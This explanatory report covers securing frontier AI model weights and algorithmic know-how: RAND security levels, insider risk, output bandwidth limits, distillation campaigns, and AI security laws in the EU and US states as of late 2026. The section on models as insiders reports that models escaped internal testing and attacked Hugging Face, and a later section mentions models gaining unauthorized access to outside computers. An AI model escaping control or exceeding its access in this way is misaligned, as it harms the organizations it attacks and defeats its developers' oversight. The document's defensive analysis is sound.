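Card networks and browser makers can enforce their rules because a company they reject has no alternative. Few large shops could survive without accepting Visa, and nobody will pay for a certificate that Chrome or Firefox does not trust. Card networks and browser makers also have their own reasons to be strict, since fraud makes people wary of using cards, and users can switch to a safer browser.

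The DNA consortium could expel a member but could not exclude it from the market. An expelled company could keep selling to the same customers, perhaps more cheaply because it no longer paid for screening. Exclusion was also impractical in electricity because shutting down a utility would cut off its customers, so the 2005 act relied on fines.

Even where exclusion is possible, it is hard to use against a large company, because its customers suffer too. Some commenters on Mozilla's announcement suspected that Comodo had survived because it was too big to remove. But in 2017 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the biggest authorities, in stages over more than a year, which gave website owners time to replace them. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor.

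A private gatekeeper can also act without a hearing. One commenter accused Mozilla of being judge, jury and executioner in the DigiNotar case. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that no company has a right to a place on Firefox's list, and that users who disagree can choose another browser. That answer is fair for users, but it is little help to a certificate authority when all the major browser makers reach the same decision. Speed was still valuable in this case, because attackers were using the false certificates while Mozilla deliberated.

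An industry body for AI developers would have much less power than Visa unless customers or suppliers refused to deal with companies that failed its checks. Mitch and colleagues propose three compliance regimes, and they expect an industry-run certificate for AI security to give developers the weakest incentive to join, because a developer that stayed out would mainly risk its reputation.

When an industry has no gatekeeper to enforce a security standard, a government can create one. Under the November 2026 policy, a DNA supplier that does not screen will lose its federally funded customers, even if it is based abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty. However, a supplier with enough customers elsewhere could ignore the American rules.

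## Protecting model weights and training infrastructure

A frontier model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, about as much as a laptop's drive holds. Staff use them to train the model, study it, run it inside the company and answer customers, so a developer cannot simply lock them away. Most of the vocabulary for discussing how to protect weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND.

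### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier developers and from government. It first defined the attackers to defend against, as nuclear regulators do with a design basis threat. It described five classes of attack operation and matched each with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop operations in the third class but not those in the fourth.

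| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access only for those who need it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
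| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Central storage, software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, encryption while the model runs, a hardware limit on outgoing data |
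| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage cut off from all outside networks, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Insiders usually have far less money and skill than a criminal group, but RAND puts both in the same class because stopping either takes a similar investment.

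The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class every year, but only a handful of the fifth. A developer at SL4 would therefore be exposed mainly to operations that a major power considered a top priority, which could well include stealing the world's best AI model.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They range from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribed employees, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Eight are probably beyond attackers below the fourth class, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so even excellent software security will not stop an employee who accepts a bribe.

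RAND calls for independent layers of defense: two at security level 3 (SL3), four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped an attacker 70% of the time, the attacker would have a 9% chance of getting through two layers, a 0.8% chance with four, and less than a 0.01% chance with eight. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. At Y-12, the nuclear site that three activists broke into in 2012, poor maintenance and complacency had weakened several layers at once.

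The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. RAND describes its lists as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard. A company that has adopted every SL4 measure still can't be sure of stopping an intelligence service.

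### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

Every copy of the weights is another target. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's systems.

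SL2 therefore confines weights to servers, and SL3 confines them to a small number of closely managed servers. Some developers were slow to meet even the SL2 requirement. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

Limiting the number of people with access to the weights also helps. If each employee has a one in a thousand chance of secretly working for a foreign power, the chance that at least one person with access is a spy is 63% when 1,000 employees can copy the weights and 3% when only 30 can. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to people numbering in the low tens, while others considered such a sharp cut unnecessary or unworkable.

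Better software can make this choice easier, because most people who work with a model don't need to read the weights file itself. A researcher might submit an experiment to a server that holds the weights and get back only the results, which lets them study the model without being able to copy it.

Two-person authorization requires a second employee to approve sensitive actions, such as moving the weights. Certificate authorities protect their most valuable keys in a similar way. In the invented example, a thief would now need two spies. The chance of finding at least two among 30 employees is only about 0.04%, but among 1,000 it is 26%, so the rule works best when few people have access. The real risk is higher, because an intelligence service that knows about the rule can recruit a second person. The rule also does little good if approvers don't read the requests.

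### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored or sent between computers. To run the model, however, a chip has to decrypt them, and someone who controls the computer at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that neither the rest of the computer nor its administrator can read. Before the chip receives the decryption key, it has to prove with a digital signature that it is genuine and running approved software.

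RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use with large models. It still has weaknesses. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips the protection partly depends on a separate processor, and that commercial products do not claim to withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

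RAND also recommends developing a sealed device for running models, similar to the ones that hold certificate keys. It would be much harder to build, since a frontier model needs many powerful chips working together. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-proof device for weights eighth, though both are still partly research projects.

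### A limit on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than most things people steal from computers, and a developer can turn this to its advantage. If the only connection out of a secure area is slow, a thief needs a long time to send the file through it. The time in seconds is

8 × (size of the file in bytes) / (speed in bits per second)

because each byte has eight bits. A 1-terabyte file has 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits a second, slower than most home internet connections, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. At 100 kilobits a second it takes about 2.5 years, by which time newer models will probably have overtaken the stolen one.

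The limit has to be built into hardware that cannot send data any faster, because an intruder who controls the system could change a software setting. A hardware limit works even if nobody notices the theft, and it gives the security team more time to notice. However, a thief who accepts a slightly worse copy can compress the weights. Shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would cut the transfer time from 2.5 years to less than eight months. The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so the developer still needs guards and searches.

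RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some said they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others said they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both views may be right, depending on what the model is for. At 100 kilobits a second, a model can send out about 2,300 words of plain text a second, enough for some 500 people reading at normal speed. That could suit a model used only for internal research.

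A public service needs a much higher limit on outgoing data. Sending 100 million users about 750 words each per day takes roughly 0.4 terabytes a day. A limit high enough for this traffic would let a thief send out a 1-terabyte file in 2.5 days, but only by using the whole limit and leaving nothing for customers. Dividing the service among 100 sites, each with a hundredth of the limit, would raise the time at any one site to 250 days, but it would also create 100 copies of the weights to guard.

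### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. About 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data center companies take part in the technical work. The first draft of these requirements, by Thiergart and colleagues, appeared in March 2026. It contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, physical protection and supply chains.

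The draft builds on Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, which many high-security organizations already use. The catalog requires two people for certain actions, but each organization chooses which ones. The draft adds that these should include operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them, and that at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

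The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. The 43 controls therefore cover only part of what SL5 requires, concentrating on what takes years to prepare, above all buildings and hardware. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly replace a data center whose walls are inadequate. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalize a design, so developers have to act before the chips go on sale.

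Under the draft, all work on the protected models takes place on a network with no connection to the internet. Within this network, the weights stay in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building, and its computers run only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed. Hardware limits outgoing data, although the task force hasn't yet set a figure. Data that exceeds the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centers.

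The buildings follow many of the rules for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and people enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. The walls are shielded because computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The equipment racks that hold the weights have additional shielding, which must weaken the signals by a factor of 10 billion.

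The draft sorts staff into five groups by how much damage they could do. Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the one for government clearances, and the top two groups also have interviews. The company repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months. Only people in the top group may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times.

A private company cannot search intelligence files, just as chemical companies cannot check their staff against the terrorist watchlist. The task force is unsure whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help. It also hasn't settled how to vet foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much employee monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

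### Sabotage and models as insiders

The draft also covers sabotage of training infrastructure. Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that this threat would remain even if China caught up and no longer needed to steal American models. If two countries were nearly level and each used AI to speed up its AI research, damaging the other's training runs could decide the race. An attacker might also plant harmful examples in a model's training data. Under the draft, outside data must stay in a separate area until it passes automated checks, and people review what the checks flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current method reliably catches a sophisticated attempt.

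A capable model may act against its developer, and it often has access that no outsider could get. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from internal testing and carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data help against models as well as spies, but the draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at models.

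### Algorithmic insights

A rival that cannot steal a model may be able to steal the knowledge of how to build one. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, such as a cheaper way to train them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a separate RAND study published in July 2026, examines how to protect them. It draws on the literature and on 20 experts, and identifies 44 ways to steal insights. Most of these also appear in the 2024 report, but six are new, including drawing information out of employees in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

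Stolen algorithmic insights can be worth more than any single model, because the thief can use them in every model they build. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved about every eight months the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, two years of progress reduces the computing power needed to an eighth. But a thief without chips, data and skilled engineers has little use for the insights, unless they can sell them to someone who has all three.

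Model weights are harder to steal because the files are large, but insights take up little space. A page of notes is about 5,000 bytes and would pass through a 100-kilobit-per-second connection in 0.4 seconds. Employees can also remember many insights and explain them to others in person. Copies are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A developer can keep engineers from copying the weights and still let them do their jobs, but it can't keep them from knowing the techniques they use every day.

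The experts considered human sources the greatest threat. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. The main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), which face the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5:

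- ISL1 adds a few basic measures to SL1, such as software that detects intruders on important computers.
- At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and departing employees go through a formal exit procedure.
- ISL3 has formal compartments with lists of who may enter each one. Staff cannot use their own devices for AI research, and software looks for unusual behavior.
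- At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments. Staff must follow strict rules on foreign travel, report certain relationships and work remotely only from approved places.
- At ISL5, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. All work on the insights takes place in isolated, shielded buildings, which may include living quarters.

The higher security levels would make research much harder, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization common in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts in the 2026 study disagreed less about how large these drawbacks were than about whether the security justified them. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and shielding essential for defending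 against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let developers decide which insights deserve protection. This is sensible because some insights lose their value within weeks, when another team makes the same discovery, as happened more slowly with the hydrogen bomb. A company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and most of its insights at only ISL2.

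### Known thefts

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets involved know-how rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 500 confidential files about the chips and data centers the company uses for AI, while secretly working with technology companies in China. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped Ding, because he had legitimate access and the files were small compared with a frontier model.

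The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023 and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

Thefts may be more common than the short list of known cases suggests. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer could also have had its weights stolen without knowing it.

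### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, and acquire some of that model's abilities without breaking into anything. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but most frontier developers forbid rivals from distilling them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Published in September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names those three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. The three US agencies think the Chinese government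 was probably aware of the campaigns.

Defenses against weight theft don't help much here, because the model's answers are the product that the developer sells. RAND's SL3 measures include limiting how much each account can use the model, but the accounts in Anthropic's case averaged only about 670 exchanges each, fewer than many honest customers have with Claude. According to the agencies, the companies also spread their requests across several cloud services and resellers, and switched routes when a developer blocked one. Developers therefore have to look for groups of accounts that behave alike and share what they find with each other.

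Even that would not catch everything. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) points out that a company can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct copying. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copied answers and how much from its developer's own research. Distillation does not produce an exact copy, but it can still spread dangerous abilities because, as Anthropic argues, the new model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If much of a model's ability can leak through its answers, guarding the weights will keep that ability from rivals only for a limited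 time. The weights are still worth protecting, since a thief who has them immediately gets everything the model can do.

### How well companies protect their models

Anthropic has published more about its security than most developers have. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is different from SL3. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorization for access to weights, a list of approved programs that staff computers may run, and limits on outgoing data. ASL-3 was meant to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing. Anthropic did not promise that it would stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. SL3 does cover insiders, so ASL-3 was less ambitious in that respect.

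Other developers had promised less. Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI's framework committed it to no specific security measures. The two companies' documents date from early 2025, and their actual security may have been better than what they promised.

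In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with some much lower and perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, informed by Thiergart's work with the companies' security teams.

The most recent evidence suggests that the two leading companies had not got much further. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers reached them, but they fit Thiergart's estimate and Anthropic's description of what ASL-3 was for. If they are right, a skilled intelligence service could probably steal some of the world's most capable models.

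### Whether SL5 is achievable

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and RAND thought developers would probably need help from the national security community. Thiergart listed further obstacles in 2025: many of the best AI researchers are not American citizens, government clearances take too long, and few engineers want to move to a remote desert site. It was also unclear whether a company could keep serving customers at SL5.

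That last problem may become less important. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to get a growing share of a model's value from using it for their own research, which they can do on an isolated network. A company could keep its most dangerous model there and sell access to a weaker one. But if customers wanted the best model, the company would give up a great deal of revenue, and a competitor that sold its own best model would gain those customers.

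Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, accepts that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo proposes a national program to build the tools and buildings now, so that the country can use them if needed. The government would start with small pilot data centers that run models but do not train them, then build full-size ones with private companies. The program would cost tens of billions of dollars. Part of that would pay for computing power that developers need anyway, but no company is likely to fund the rest when most of the benefit goes to others.

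SL5 also falls short of perfect security. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was about three years late but could still succeed, and would at least make attacks much more expensive. The second claim is easier to defend, since shielded walls and a slow outgoing connection would make theft harder even in a data center that never met the full standard. The 2028 or 2029 target looks optimistic if the leading companies are still struggling to reach SL3, especially since some of the chips that SL5 needs aren't available yet.

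## The rules frontier AI developers face now

Some laws require a frontier AI developer to publish how it protects its model weights, and usually to do what it has described, while others require the protection itself to meet a standard. As of December 2026, the European Union imposes a standard, though a vague one, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require publication. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements, apart from the security framework that the 2026 defense act calls for in military AI contracts.

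### The European standard

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, and the European Commission can add other models. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and include ensuring adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

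The act does not define "adequate". Independent experts drafted a code of practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can show compliance by signing the code, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still meet the act's duty and show the Commission how they do so.

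Under the security chapter, each signatory sets a goal that names the attackers it means to withstand. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The first two groups are roughly the attackers that SL3 should stop. The code does not name foreign intelligence services, but a company with one of the world's best models would struggle to deny that it expects them. Because each company writes its own goal, the Commission would have to challenge one that left states out.

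The code also lists measures a signatory should take. It should keep a register of every place that stores the weights, encrypt them in storage, and review at least every six months who is allowed to access them. It should also run background checks on people who could get access. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is close to the mix of basic measures and performance goals that suits nuclear sites. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

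The Commission's AI Office checks compliance and can demand documents and evaluate models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026. At that rate for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A fine of that size could change a company's security budget. But the Commission would first have to prove that the company's protection was inadequate, and courts have not yet had time to decide what counts as adequate.

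### Three states that require a published plan

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three laws share much of their wording, partly because New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

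All three cover models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Only large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue, must publish a plan. A start-up with an equally capable model but $50 million in revenue would not have to publish one, nor would a rich company that reached the frontier with less computing power than the threshold.

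The plan, called a frontier AI framework, must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists this duty to protect weights for California, and the New York and Illinois laws repeat it almost word for word. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer has not published the weights, which would include the weights of a model that customers use online.

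None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security. A developer could comply by publishing a plan to stop only amateurs and then following it. The legislatures had a more modest aim. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) declares an intent to create more transparency and acknowledges that safety also depends on developers taking due care.

A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and in all three states the attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

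This gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer promises that two employees will approve every copy of the weights, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If both let one employee copy the weights without anyone else's approval, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation in California. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may help a little, because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while the Illinois law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. All three states also let companies redact details to protect their cybersecurity. Redaction is sensible because a complete public description of a company's defenses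 would help thieves, but it also makes a weak plan harder to recognize.

### Who checks the plans

The states differ most in how they check compliance. California requires no outside audit, so its attorney general has to rely largely on published documents, incident reports and employee whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation.

New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates cybersecurity at banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make rules under the act as broad, and suggests that the department may seek a leading role in AI. The department's rules could make the plans more specific. It is less clear whether the department could legally require a minimum level of security, because the act itself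 only requires developers to describe their practices.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require a yearly outside audit. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

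These are stronger protections than most company audits offer, but the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The audit also tests whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether a skilled thief could copy the weights. The developer has to publish the report and send it to the state, but it can redact both versions, so state officials may never read the most important security findings.

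| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Security duty | Reach an adequate level | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it |
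| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | State attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Outside auditor and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. At the rate above, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million in the March amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A public lawsuit over broken security promises would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

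### When a developer must report a theft

The states also require developers to report critical safety incidents. California gives a developer 15 days to tell its Office of Emergency Services, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. If an incident threatens someone's life, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

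The definition of an incident covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model in March and the developer discovers this in June. If nobody has been hurt, none of the three laws requires a report, even though June may be the best time for the government to look for the thief and warn other developers. A publicly traded company would have to disclose a material breach to investors under separate securities rules.

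The EU's code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved, and it specifically mentions copied weights. An American company that signed the code might therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft that it could lawfully keep from the state governments of California, New York and Illinois.

### What companies promise

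The state laws enforce whatever a company has promised, so what they require depends on each company's framework. Most of the frameworks began as voluntary documents, which companies agreed to write at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic's promise to stop attackers without state backing is more specific than most. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework tied its protection to RAND's levels, from SL2 for some dangerous models to SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, and the commercial condition could excuse Meta from almost any measure that cost too much.

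Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored each criterion, and others then checked the scores for consistency. Security against theft falls under "risk treatment", along with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so the scores in the right-hand column reflect more than security.

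| Company | Overall | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% |

The other four companies scored between 8% and 24% overall, and the median for all 12 was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could promise much more without inventing anything new.

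The researchers describe the benchmark as aspirational, so low scores don't show that the companies were reckless. They scored documents rather than actual security, which may be better or worse than a company promises. SaferAI also helped write the framework of one of the 12 companies, the Emirati company G42. Some scores are out of date. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the researchers had assessed.

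The wording of the companies' frameworks is more worrying than their scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together. xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, then removed the thresholds from the final version. The state laws still allow a company to weaken its promises, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

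Six companies that agreed in Seoul to write frameworks, including Mistral and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, had not published them when Stelling and colleagues wrote. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the commitment nor published a framework.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which created a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models before release. Officials first develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

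The order does not allow this process to be used as authority to require a license, clearance or permit. A developer can decline to take part without breaking a rule or facing a penalty under the order. But the export directive issued ten days later may make developers reluctant to refuse.

The order does not require developers to protect their weights. It names protecting American technology from theft as a policy goal, but its only specific security terms for this process cover how the government handles models it receives. Access must be subject to suitable protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It adds that the voluntary process could miss dangerous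 models if major developers don't take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short.

### The unpublished framework

On August 4, officials presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from leaks, which Nolan (2026) collects in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

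According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a source familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Companies submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review them. Open-weight models, including those from Chinese companies that worry U.S. officials most, appear to be outside the framework.

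The leaks also describe what may be the closest thing to a federal security requirement for weights. During the review, submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company limits its own employees' use of them. If this is accurate, it would reduce insider risk when a model is new and most valuable to a thief. But these protections would last at most 30 days, and a thief could already copy a nearly finished version during the months of training and testing before the review.

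The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner listed basic questions that remained unanswered, such as which models it covers and whether developers can also share their models with foreign governments.

### Government help for willing companies

Another presidential document is more relevant to preventing theft. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, is mainly about the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. But it also gave several agencies, including the NSA and the Department of Energy, 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI technologies. The Department of Energy has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets.

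The partnerships may provide government help in the areas where companies most need it: sharing intelligence about threats, jointly testing companies' defenses, improving the physical and computer security of data centers, vetting personnel, and supporting security research that companies cannot do alone.

The memorandum requires the agencies to offer help, which developers can decline without penalty. It sets no security level and provides no new money. It also orders the agencies to set baseline security practices for their own AI. Those practices could spread to developers through government contracts, but they would not automatically cover models the government does not use.

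### The White House Accord

The newest agreement followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers run some of the most capable models, did not sign.

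Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemicals.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
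- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives reports from the other layers.

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on one. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

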